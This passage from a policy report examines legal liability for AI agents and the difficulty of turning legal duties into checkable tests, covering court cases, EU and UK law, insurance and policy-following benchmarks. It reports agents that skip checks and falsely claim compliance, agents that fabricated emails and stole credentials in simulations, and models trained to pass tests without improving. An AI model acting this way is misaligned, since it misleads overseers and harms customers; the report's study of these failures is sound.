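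The FCA has also reminded firms that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting regulatory obligations when they use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The ICO takes the same view on personal data, Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*. Reed and colleagues consider whether this position holds when an agent does something that nobody at the firm wanted or expected.

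Whether a firm is liable for its agent's mistake depends on the kind of duty the firm has. Data protection and British financial regulation mostly require firms to achieve an outcome, and in theory the reason for a failure is irrelevant. The rules for online platforms instead require care and skill in managing risks, so a platform that took proper precautions may have complied even if its agent made a serious mistake.

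Under the GDPR, an organisation is responsible if it decides why and how to process personal data. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing an agent that can decide this itself is such a decision, so the organisation can't deny responsibility for what the agent does. The Dutch data protection authority rejected a similar defence from the country's tax authority, whose scoring system had marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. The tax authority had argued that no human personally decided to discriminate.

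That defence would probably fail for British financial firms too. However, the Mills Review, published by the FCA in 2026 on AI in retail finance, leaves the question to future reform of liability law.

In practice, even duties to achieve an outcome are less strict than they look. Regulators often treat firms more leniently if they follow published guidance. Firms comply mainly through governance systems, which reduce risk but can't remove it, so regulators find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. Reed and colleagues conclude that the real standard is closer to "due diligence", which demands more than reasonable care but less than perfection. A bank whose well-tested agent unexpectedly gave a few customers bad advice would still have to put things right, but it might avoid a large fine.

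Reed and colleagues also see a problem with holding only the regulated firm responsible, since regulation assumes that the firm knows its risks and can control them. When a firm buys an agent, the suppliers may keep its weaknesses secret or not know about them. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm primarily responsible but also hold suppliers responsible according to how much they contributed to the risk, what they knew and controlled, and how able they were to prevent the harm. Microsoft funded the research, although this proposal would give companies like Microsoft more responsibility.

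Like reporting rules, liability can discourage firms from monitoring their agents, because a regulator could use what they find against them. Regulators could weaken this disincentive by reducing penalties for firms that monitor properly and report the results.

### What courts have decided

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's website said that it gave no such discounts after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

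Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's answers were accurate.

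*Who Owns the Agent?* draws the lesson that "if it acts on your website, it is your responsibility". That lesson is broader than the decision, which rested on negligence. A company that had tested its chatbot carefully might have won. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The tribunal also didn't have to decide whether the airline could recover the money from whoever built the chatbot, or who would be liable if an agent acted outside the company's own systems.

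In the United States, both developers and their customers may face claims over harm caused by software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, which supplies employers with screening software. In 2024, a federal court in California allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense. In May 2025, the court provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join an age discrimination claim. Neither decision found that Workday had discriminated.

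In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon sued over Comet, a Perplexity browser whose agent can shop through a customer's account. In March 2026, a federal judge granted a preliminary order against Perplexity, finding that Comet probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had refused it, even though the customers had agreed. Perplexity appealed. The case concerns access to accounts, so it doesn't settle who is liable if a shopping agent harms someone.

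The Hangzhou Internet Court in China heard a case about a chatbot that gave a user false information about a university campus and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court held that the chatbot was not a legal person and that its offer did not bind the company behind it. It treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault. His claim failed because the company had taken reasonable precautions and he had not proved a loss. The court did not have to decide whether an agent's offer would bind a company that had authorised the agent to make offers.

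### Strict liability for software in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the previous rules still cover older ones. A victim must prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A court can consider whether the product continues to learn after its release when deciding if it was as safe as people are entitled to expect.

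The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. The court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. If the battery fire happened in an EU country, the neighbour could use these rules to claim against the developer without finding out who made a mistake.

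Many losses caused by agents fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, except property or data used only for professional purposes. Car rental businesses could not use it to claim for lost bookings, nor could the battery buyer use it to recover the price of unwanted stock. Unless national law removes the defence, a developer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That should be hard to prove for a common failure such as prompt injection.

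The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal, and AIhub describes the withdrawal as part of a wider retreat from accountability just as companies were deploying more agents. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive therefore depend largely on national law, and what a victim has to prove may vary by country.

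### Britain, China and the United States

Britain has strict liability for defective products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but it is unclear whether software supplied online counts as a product. The Law Commission is reviewing this area of law and will accept responses to its consultation paper of 8 October 2026, *Product liability*, until 14 January 2027. The government will also consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches caused by insecure technology, according to Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*. This could affect who is liable when an agent steals or misuses credentials, but ministers have not said whether they want a right to sue, new duties on software companies or both.

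In 2026, China's Supreme People's Court took a fault-based approach to software, under which developers and providers owe greater duties as their systems become more autonomous. The maker of an agent that can pay suppliers would therefore have to take more precautions than the maker of a chatbot. This approach is flexible, but a victim still has to show that the company took too few precautions. For example, if an agent managing a battery caused a fire, a neighbour harmed by it could lose the case if the developer had tested the agent thoroughly and was not otherwise at fault.

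The US SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Two terms in that description, "unintended" and "third party", could cause disputes. A malicious user might want an action that the developer did not intend. The developer could then have to pay for a fraud the user planned if the developer's intention is what matters, but could escape liability if the user's intention matters. A "third party" would presumably include the neighbour with the burned house. It might also include the car rental businesses that used PocketOS, but perhaps not PocketOS itself, which chose to use the agent.

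In the meantime, American authorities can act against companies under existing law. According to Brinsa, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. His position resembles that of British regulators, but it doesn't determine how a developer and a deployer should divide the cost of harm.

### Should the deployer answer for everything?

One simple rule would make the deployer pay for all the harm its agent causes and then try to recover the money from the developer. Victims would know whom to sue. The deployer chose to use the agent, decides what it can access and profits from it. The deployer can also often prevent harm easily, for example by not giving a coding agent the credentials for a live database.

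But the deployer usually can't inspect or correct the model. Suppose an agent has a flaw that costs each of its 10,000 deployers an average of £500 a year, and the developer could fix it for £1 million. The flaw costs the deployers £5 million a year, so it is worth fixing. But no deployer would pay £1 million to avoid a £500 loss, and under this rule the developer doesn't bear the losses. Deployers might switch to a safer agent, but only if they could tell which was safer.

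Large developers can also use their contracts to leave the risk with deployers. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised their freedom to do this. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and that responsibility should sit with those best able to prevent harm. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for both developers and deployers, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

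interface would move responsibility towards developers as agents become more autonomous and users lose control. It compares this with Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the companies behind the technology once a vehicle can drive itself. The comparison is useful, but self-driving cars must pass an official approval process and do one well-defined job. A general-purpose agent may have no such approval, and its deployer decides whether it will sort emails or pay invoices. If a deployer removed the spending limit on its agent, it would make little sense to excuse the company because the agent was highly autonomous.

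### Shared liability, insurance and strict liability for developers

The main alternatives would change who pays first and who pays in the end.

| Approach | Benefit to the victim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer pays for everything | One obvious defendant | The deployer may be unable to fix the model or pay the claim |
| Shared liability | Several possible sources of money | The companies may spend years arguing over their shares |
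| Compulsory insurance | Money is available even if the company fails | Insurers may be unable to price the risk |
| Strict developer liability | No need to prove carelessness | The developer may pay for how others use its product |

Shared liability best matches how control is divided between developers and deployers. Claims can still be simple for victims if the law lets them recover the whole sum from any liable company and leaves the companies to settle their shares between themselves. But victims must still prove a case against at least one company, and the companies have most of the evidence. Disclosure rules like those in the Product Liability Directive would help, provided the companies had kept the relevant records.

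Insurance can pay a victim when the deployer can't. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* suggests that deployers of certain high-risk systems could carry compulsory insurance or pay into a pooled compensation fund. The law firm prefers this to making agents legal persons, which might let the people behind them escape responsibility. An agent would also need its own money to compensate anyone.

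British law already uses insurance this way for self-driving cars. The insurer pays people injured while the car drives itself and can then claim from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to investigate the software. But motor insurers have decades of accident data, and most crashes are independent of each other.

Agents that share a model can fail at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, and in a normal year one in 1,000 causes £200,000 of harm. The insurer pays ten claims totalling £2 million, or £200 per deployer before its own costs. If a faulty update then leads 1 per cent of the agents to cause the same amount of harm each in one week, the insurer owes £20 million on 100 claims. It could limit the cover, buy reinsurance or charge more, but a small deployer might no longer be able to afford the policy. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able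 to exclude harm from generative AI by adding standard wording to general business policies.

Strict liability for developers would give them the strongest reason to fix a shared flaw, and a large developer can spread the cost across its customers. Critics object that strict liability would make useful agents more expensive, discourage new companies and punish developers for mistakes they couldn't prevent. The last objection is strong when a deployer ignores instructions or gives an agent access it was never designed to have. It is weaker for common failures that the developer found in its own tests.

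Small firms need some protection, but exempting them completely would leave their victims worse off, and a company might put its riskiest agent in a small subsidiary to qualify for the exemption. The Product Liability Directive offers a compromise. A larger company that uses a small company's software as a component of its product can agree by contract not to recover its losses from the small company, but the victim's right to compensation is unaffected. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for that product.

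For injuries and damage to people's homes, it seems best to hold developers strictly liable and deployers liable only if they were at fault. The developer would have to compensate victims of a defective agent, and a deployer that set careless limits would also have to contribute. For ordinary business losses, contracts and insurance may be enough, because companies can negotiate limits before they use an agent. But a small company buying a standard product from a large developer often can't negotiate, so courts would still need to refuse to enforce unfair exclusions of liability.

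### When two firms' agents cause one loss

Suppose the battery supplier's sales agent tells the buyer's purchasing agent that a shipment is only 30 per cent charged, when it is fully charged. The supplier also asks for the batteries to be kept cool, but the purchasing agent leaves this out when it books space in a third company's warehouse. The warehouse gets hot, the batteries catch fire, and the owner loses £100,000 of property.

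A court would normally ask whether the fire would have happened without each mistake. Assume that fully charged batteries would have been safe in a cool warehouse, and that batteries with a 30 per cent charge would have been safe in a hot one. Both mistakes were then necessary for the fire, so both contributed to it. The supplier might argue that the purchasing agent's omission broke the chain of causation, but that argument is weak if the supplier knew that customers sometimes store batteries in hot places.

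If the batteries would have caught fire even at a 30 per cent charge, the sales agent's false statement didn't cause the loss. An expert may be able to test this with similar batteries. Establishing what the agents told each other will be harder if one firm has deleted its messages.

**Foreseeability and fault.** English courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have foreseen the exact sequence of events. Each company will say that it couldn't have predicted its agent's mistake, but a fire is a foreseeable result of giving wrong information about batteries. As with pricing agents, published warnings make it harder for a company to claim that it was surprised. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) lists behaviour that the DRCF described in March, including agents that fabricated emails and stole credentials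 in simulations.

The warehouse owner must also prove that each company was careless. The supplier could have compared the stated charge with a reading from the batteries, and the buyer could have had its software copy storage instructions automatically. A court would weigh the cost of these precautions against the danger. If both firms had taken sensible precautions and their agents still produced the error together, perhaps neither would be liable in negligence. The owner would then bear the £100,000 loss or claim on its own insurance. Strict product liability wouldn't help, because both the EU directive and the British Act exclude property used only for business.

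Under English law, if both firms were careless, the warehouse owner could claim the full £100,000 from either one. The firm that paid could then ask a court to order the other to contribute a fair share, based on each firm's responsibility for the damage. If the court held the supplier 60 per cent responsible and the buyer 40 per cent, a supplier that had paid everything could recover £40,000. If the buyer had gone bankrupt, the supplier might recover nothing.

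The developers of the two agents could also have to contribute. Suppose the purchasing agent's developer knew that its product often dropped safety instructions when summarising messages, but did not warn its customers. A court might make that developer responsible for 20 per cent and reduce the buyer's share to 20 per cent. The buyer would have to prove that the developer was liable to the warehouse owner, which could require the developer's internal test results. The buyer's contract with the developer might rule out such a claim, in which case the buyer would have to pay the developer's £20,000 share as well as its own.

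## Why legal duties are hard to turn into tests

After a warehouse fire, a court can take months to decide whether a supplier was careful enough. An auditor who has to approve an agent before anyone uses it needs a test that gives an answer without a trial, and so does a program that checks 10,000 actions a day. Some legal duties convert easily into such tests, but others lose most of their meaning when converted.

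### What makes a rule checkable

A rule is checkable if it meets four conditions:

- Its terms refer to facts that somebody can observe, such as a price or a time.
- Somebody holds those facts and can hand them to the examiner.
- Different examiners who apply the test to the same facts get the same answer.
- Passing the test goes with a lower risk of the harm that the rule exists to prevent.

The table grades five sample rules.

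| Rule | Observable terms? | Does somebody hold the facts? | Same answer from different examiners? | Does passing track the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spending cap | Yes | Yes, if all payments go through one account | Yes, once the rule settles tax and the period | Partly; it limits losses but allows useless purchases |
| "Log every action" | Mostly | Yes, though developer and deployer may each hold part | Only if the rule defines an action | Weakly; a log that nobody reads prevents little |
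| "Seek approval for high-impact actions" | Approval is; impact may appear only later | Partly; outsiders may learn of the impact first | Not in middling cases | Only if reviewers notice errors |
| "Act in the customer's interest" | No | Partly; some of the facts are in the customer's head | No | Closely, because the duty names the goal itself |
| "Do not collude" | Messages are; an unspoken understanding isn't | Rivals each hold part | Often, if the rivals made contact | Partly; prices can stay high without an agreement |

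A duty to "log every action" is hard to test because examiners can count actions differently. If the purchasing agent calls its model 20 times before sending one order, an examiner could count one action or 21. A company that logged only the order would pass under the first count but not the second.

The spending cap does best on the first three conditions, while the duty to act in the customer's interest does best on the fourth. This is because people usually make a goal observable by replacing it with a similar goal they can measure. "Act in the customer's interest" could become "choose the cheapest of three quotations", which any program can check. An agent would then pass the test by buying the cheapest battery, even if the battery didn't fit the product.

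Examiners may also agree less than they seem to. Suppose two examiners review the same 100 orders to decide whether the agent acted in its customer's interest, and each approves 90. If each picked those 90 at random, they would still agree on about 82 orders. If they actually agree on 86, they have done better than chance by only 4 orders out of a possible 18, or 22 per cent. Statisticians call this figure Cohen's kappa. A regulator could measure it among its own staff before imposing a test on anyone else.

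### Rules, standards and open texture

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards* compares fixed rules with open-ended duties, which he calls "standards" (unrelated to technical standards). For Kaplow, the difference is that officials decide what a fixed rule requires before people act, but decide what an open-ended duty requires afterwards, case by case. Fixed rules therefore cost more to write, while open-ended duties cost more to apply, both for courts and for people who need advice on what they mean.

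Fixed rules make more sense the more decisions they cover. Say a fixed rule costs £2 million to write and £1 to apply to each decision, while an open-ended duty costs £100,000 to write and £200 to apply. The fixed rule becomes cheaper overall after about 9,550 decisions. A company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would reach that number within a day.

The saving depends on the decisions being similar. Kaplow pointed out that a fixed rule needn't be simple, so officials could write a separate limit for each kind of goods, contract and customer. But each limit would add to the work of writing the rule, and officials would have to think of the cases in advance.

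In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic explanation of why rules leave some cases unclear. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it's less certain whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Hart called this uncertainty "open texture" and thought it arose because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they would want in the cases they didn't foresee.

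A rule against payments above £5,000 without approval is hard to turn into a test if it doesn't define "payment". It covers a bank transfer, but it may or may not cover an agent that promises a supplier £6,000 of future orders in return for a discount, or one that gives up a £6,000 refund to settle an argument. Software can enforce either reading, but engineers can't determine which one the drafters wanted if they never considered the question.

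Even a well-chosen measure can become unreliable once people have a reason to score well on it. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem, now known as Goodhart's law, in 1975 in connection with British monetary policy. England's ambulance services later had a target of reaching 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that about a third of the services had "corrected" slower times to below eight minutes.

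If a rule required agents to send 5 per cent of their actions to a person for approval, a company could comply by sending the actions that were easiest to approve. With agents, a developer that knows the test can also train a model to pass it without the model behaving any better in situations the test leaves out.

### Putting traffic law into formal logic

Programmers have tried to write law as code for decades. In 1986, researchers at Imperial College London turned much of the British Nationality Act into a logic program. The program could apply rules about birth dates and parents' citizenship, but a person still had to decide whether an applicant was of "good character".

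Much of the recent effort to turn legal duties into tests has focused on traffic law, because automated vehicles need to obey it and their sensors already measure speed and distance. Yet Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll called traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined" in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020). They first studied the law, then encoded rules for dual carriageways and tested them on a public dataset.

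Researchers have used linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) gives the example that if the light is red, the car must eventually stop before the intersection. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so researchers use metric temporal logic when a rule needs a time limit. Signal temporal logic can also measure how far a car was from breaking the rule, which is more useful to an engineer than a pass or fail.

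The survey covers work on following distances and overtaking, based on German law and the Vienna Convention on road traffic. German law generally requires drivers to stay far enough back to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. A simple formal version is:

*always: if one car follows another, d ≥ vt + v²/2a − u²/2b*

Here *d* is the gap, *v* and *u* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *t* is the rear driver's reaction time, and *a* and *b* are how hard the rear and front cars can brake. The first two terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while stopping. At 108 km/h (30 metres per second), the required gap depends heavily on the other numbers:

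| Reaction time | Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 15 m |
| 1 second | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| 1 second | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 49 m |

The German rule gives none of these numbers. Somebody has to choose them and decide whether a computer that reacts faster than a person may drive closer. The survey also covers attempts to extract formal rules directly from legal texts. This could reduce the work of writing the rules by hand, but somebody would still have to choose values that the text leaves out, such as the reaction time.

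One project, described in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), involved lawyers from the start. A carmaker, a law firm and the software company BTC Embedded Systems worked on German motorway rules, clarifying the legal terms where they could and defining basic concepts such as "vehicle" and "in front of". They then wrote the rules in a formal language and ran programs that checked simulated traffic for violations.

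For many vague terms, the team wrote a "necessary" version and a "sufficient" one. For a vehicle's following distance, for example, a gap below 15 metres might always count as too small and one above 49 metres as safe. The program would return "unclear" for anything in between. This method represents open texture honestly, and it would also suit agents because a runtime check can send unclear cases to a person. However, the wider the unclear range, the more cases people have to review.

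Henry Prakken's 2017 study of Dutch traffic law found that the rules have exceptions, can conflict and take common sense to apply. For example, a car may have to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry. Formal languages also need new vocabulary as the setting changes. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), for instance, adapts a logic designed for traffic lanes to cover junctions.

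Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 without waiting for a complete formal highway code. The Act uses an open-ended standard, comparing automated vehicles with careful and competent human drivers, and Reed and colleagues describe its approval scheme as effectively a driving test for vehicles. If lawmakers needed an open-ended standard for cars, whose main dangers are physical and measurable, they will probably need a similar one for agents that negotiate contracts.

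### How reliably agents follow written policies

Tests published in 2026 suggest that giving an agent a policy in ordinary English, such as a staff handbook, is not yet a dependable way to control it. A company might do this to avoid writing the policy in formal logic, since a language model can read ordinary English.

*HANDBOOK.md* (2026) is a benchmark with 65 simulated companies, each with an expert-written handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Agents use 82 tools across six services, and 824 fixed criteria cover what they must and must not do. The best setup passed 36.2 per cent of trials, and most leading systems passed fewer than 25 per cent. Agents let recent requests override the policy, skipped checks, lost details during long tasks and claimed to have complied when they hadn't.

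Strict grading makes these scores look worse than the agents' step-by-step performance. There are about 13 criteria per company. If a pass requires all 13, an agent with an independent 92 per cent chance of meeting each one will pass only 34 per cent of trials. But a single mistake, such as sending a refund to the wrong account, can harm a customer even if the agent meets the other 12 criteria.

| Test | Task | Result |
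|---|---|---|
| HANDBOOK.md | Follow a company handbook during long office tasks | Best setup passes 36.2% of trials |
| τ³-Banking | Find and apply the right information in realistic banking work | Best score 51.3% |
| τ²-bench, airline | Apply an airline's customer service policy | GPT-5 succeeds in 60% of attempts |
| PhantomPolicy | Avoid breaking rules when the key facts are hidden | Five models break policy in 90–98% of risky cases |

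The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported the τ³-Banking result. Qwen3.8 Max scored highest, less than one percentage point ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) reports the airline result for GPT-5, an older model, based on four attempts at each of 50 tasks. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), τ²-bench mixes tasks in which the agent must act with tasks in which it must refuse.

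A compliance test should run each task more than once. Cao closely examined seven airline tasks that GPT-5 had attempted four times each. GPT-5 succeeded every time on one task, failed every time on three and had mixed results on the other three. An examiner who ran each task only once could pass or fail the agent on the mixed ones by chance. Repeating an easy task, even 1,000 times, would reveal almost nothing about how the agent handles hard ones.

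Some agents score low because the test is flawed. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench have known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Cao audited the policies in its successor, τ²-bench, for places where a competent agent could defend more than one action, and found 15 in the airline policy and two in the simpler retail policy.

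For example, the airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights but lets any passenger upgrade to another cabin. It leaves open whether an agent may upgrade a passenger first and then change the flight. Two tasks depend on this, and three models each attempted both tasks four times. Under the graders' answer key, one of the 12 attempts at the first task was correct, as were six of the 12 at the second. When the benchmark's maintainers revised the tasks, they allowed an upgrade followed by a flight change in one task and refused it in the other, without changing the policy.

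GPT-5 succeeded on 64.5 per cent of the unaffected airline tasks but 32.1 per cent of the seven affected ones. The two weaker models scored only about five percentage points lower on the affected tasks. Seven tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern suggests that the answer key penalised a particular way of resolving ambiguity. An auditor who used such a test on a company's agent could fail the agent for choosing a reasonable reading.

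The gaps in the retail policy did no harm because the software closed them. The policy lets an agent modify an order "once", which could mean one successful change or one attempt. After a successful change, the order's status no longer permits another, so the agent never has to decide which meaning applies. Cao thinks complicated policies are harder to build into tools in this way. But the airline policy was both more complicated and less protected by its tools, so comparing the two policies can't separate the effects of complexity from those of weaker protection.

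Other agents fail because they lack the facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file, titled "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance restricted to HR and managers. Nothing the agent can see reveals the restriction, so it shares the file. Each of the five models tested broke policy on 54 to 59 of 60 such risky requests and made mistakes on two to eight of 60 safe ones.

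Wu and Gong then built a checker with access to the hidden facts. It applies each proposed action to a copy of the company's records and checks for forbidden results, such as a restricted file reaching the wrong person. The checker classified 93 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 69 per cent for a filter that read only the content. The test favoured the checker because the same team designed both the checker and a small, complete set of records. A real company's records are spread over many systems and often wrong.

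A checker may also need the whole conversation. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) note in *PolicyGuard* that compliance can depend on whether the customer explicitly confirmed a change, which the amount or account number in the final request doesn't show. Their checking agent, which reads the dialogue, caught more violations than checks on individual values did, with fewer blocks. Splitting up the work can also hide information that one agent would have had. In *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), a coordinating agent in a simulated bank saw only its sub-agents' written reports, and dividing the case this way reduced compliance with the bank's policy manual.

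### How many clean trials would be enough

Suppose an examiner has a good test and the agent passes every trial. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, *p* ≈ 3/*n*

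Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials, and more if the agent fails even once:

| Failures seen | Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 474,000 |
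| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630,000 |

An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and fails once in every 100,000 would fail about once every ten days. That may be acceptable if the failure is an order for the wrong stationery, but not if it is a deleted customer database.

A computer can run 300,000 trials quickly, but grading them by hand at three minutes each would take one person 15,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Testing on this scale is therefore practical only if a program can do the grading, which again requires someone to write a checkable rule. If the grading program misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/*n*.

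The trials must be independent and resemble real use. An examiner could produce 300,000 trials by running 1,000 scenarios 300 times each. If the agent always behaved the same way in a given scenario, these would count as only 1,000 trials, and the upper limit would be 0.3 per cent. A fraudster also won't choose requests at random, so a low average failure rate provides little protection against someone who has found a wording that works.

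Developers can also keep testing new versions until one passes. A version that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, so at least one of 20 equally bad versions will probably pass. An examiner needs to know how many versions failed before the one that passed, and should use new scenarios for each test.

Testing takes many more trials when agents deal with each other. Two hundred kinds of agent form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, and 300,000 trials for each pair would come to almost 6 billion. If one developer then updated its model, the 199 pairs that included it would need another 59.7 million trials. Groups of three would add 1.3 million combinations. Nobody will test all of these, so examiners would have to concentrate on common or dangerous pairings and leave the rest untested.

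Companies told the DRCF that agents already change faster than governance processes can review them. One suggestion, much like IMDA's advice, was to release new abilities in steps and monitor them in real time. This tests agents in realistic conditions at little extra cost, but some failures will affect real customers.

The rule of three applies to behaviour that varies unpredictably. An engineer doesn't need 300,000 trials to check a spending cap in ordinary software outside the model. They can read the code and, for a simple program, prove that it never approves more than £20,000. The proof would still hold if the model changed. But it would cover only the cap, which would limit the agent's total spending only if the agent had no other way to pay.

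### The delayed EU technical standards

The European Union relies on technical standards to turn the AI Act's broad duties into tests that a company can run. If a high-risk system meets a "harmonised" standard, authorities presume that it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law before publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

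In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce the high-risk standards by April 2025. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that they missed this deadline and gives the next one as August 2025, while slides published by the Council of the EU give August 2026. The two bodies had not finished most of the standards by either date.

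To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that some drafts could skip the formal vote if the public consultation (the Enquiry) went well. Comments from the consultation would then be addressed in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned the faster process could undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, since a company that found an untestable clause during the consultation might have to comply with it until the next version.

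The Official Journal published the reference for the first of these standards, EN 18286 on quality management, in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The others were still in development that month. The table lists the standards most relevant to agents, with Nannini and colleagues' descriptions of their subjects.

| Standard | Subject | Relevance to agents | Status in October 2026 |
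|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | How the provider organises its design, testing and changes | Published |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Must take account of a system's autonomy and adaptiveness | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Many steps without approval | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Access to tools, and where to enforce permissions | In development |

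A quality management standard mainly covers how a company works. A provider could have excellent procedures for testing its recruitment agent and still sell one that ranks applicants badly. This standard, the first to arrive, is therefore among the easier ones to audit but gives the least guidance on what an agent may do.

Nannini and colleagues examined draft standards in early 2026 and found that none used "agent" as a formal category, but they believe the standards' subjects are broad enough to cover agents. Most of the drafts were confidential, so they inferred much of this from what the Act requires. For example, they reason that a cybersecurity standard for systems that use tools must deal with permissions. They also cite a less hopeful report in which the Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

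Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's measures of performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) don't suit agents, although robustness comes closest. Accuracy is easy to define for software that labels X-rays, because a doctor can confirm the diagnosis. It is harder to define for an agent running a shop, because the agent makes hundreds of linked decisions and there may be several good ways to run the shop. Consistency could even be harmful if the agent kept making the same mistake.

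Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that industry's large role in writing standards could weaken the standards. Companies have the technical knowledge needed to write them, but they also have to pay to comply with them. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) addressed the openness of this process. Without a public record of who proposed a threshold and why, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was based on safety or cost.

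The Commission wants to speed up standard-setting in general. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports a plan to cut the average time from six years to four and to clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications" as a fallback. Agents could still change a great deal in four years. A standard begun just before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would have been due in late 2026.

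### Three ways to regulate what nobody can fully test

Lawmakers can respond to these difficulties by writing narrow fixed rules, by imposing open-ended duties and enforcing them after something goes wrong, or by making companies produce evidence that their agents are safe.

| Approach | Example for the battery buyer | Main advantage | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow fixed rules | No payment above £20,000 without approval | A program can enforce them before the agent acts | Harm outside the wording |
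| Open-ended duties, enforced afterwards | Take reasonable care when using purchasing agents | They cover cases nobody foresaw | Certainty, and the chance to prevent the first harm |
| Duties to produce safety evidence | Show why the agent is safe enough for this use | Companies must look for problems before release | Cheap, quick approval, and some independence from the company's own account |

Fixed rules suit limits on money, access and irreversible actions, because a company can usually state those limits exactly. But an agent may find a way to complete its task that the rules don't mention. Lawmakers can then add it to the rules, though often only after someone has suffered a loss.

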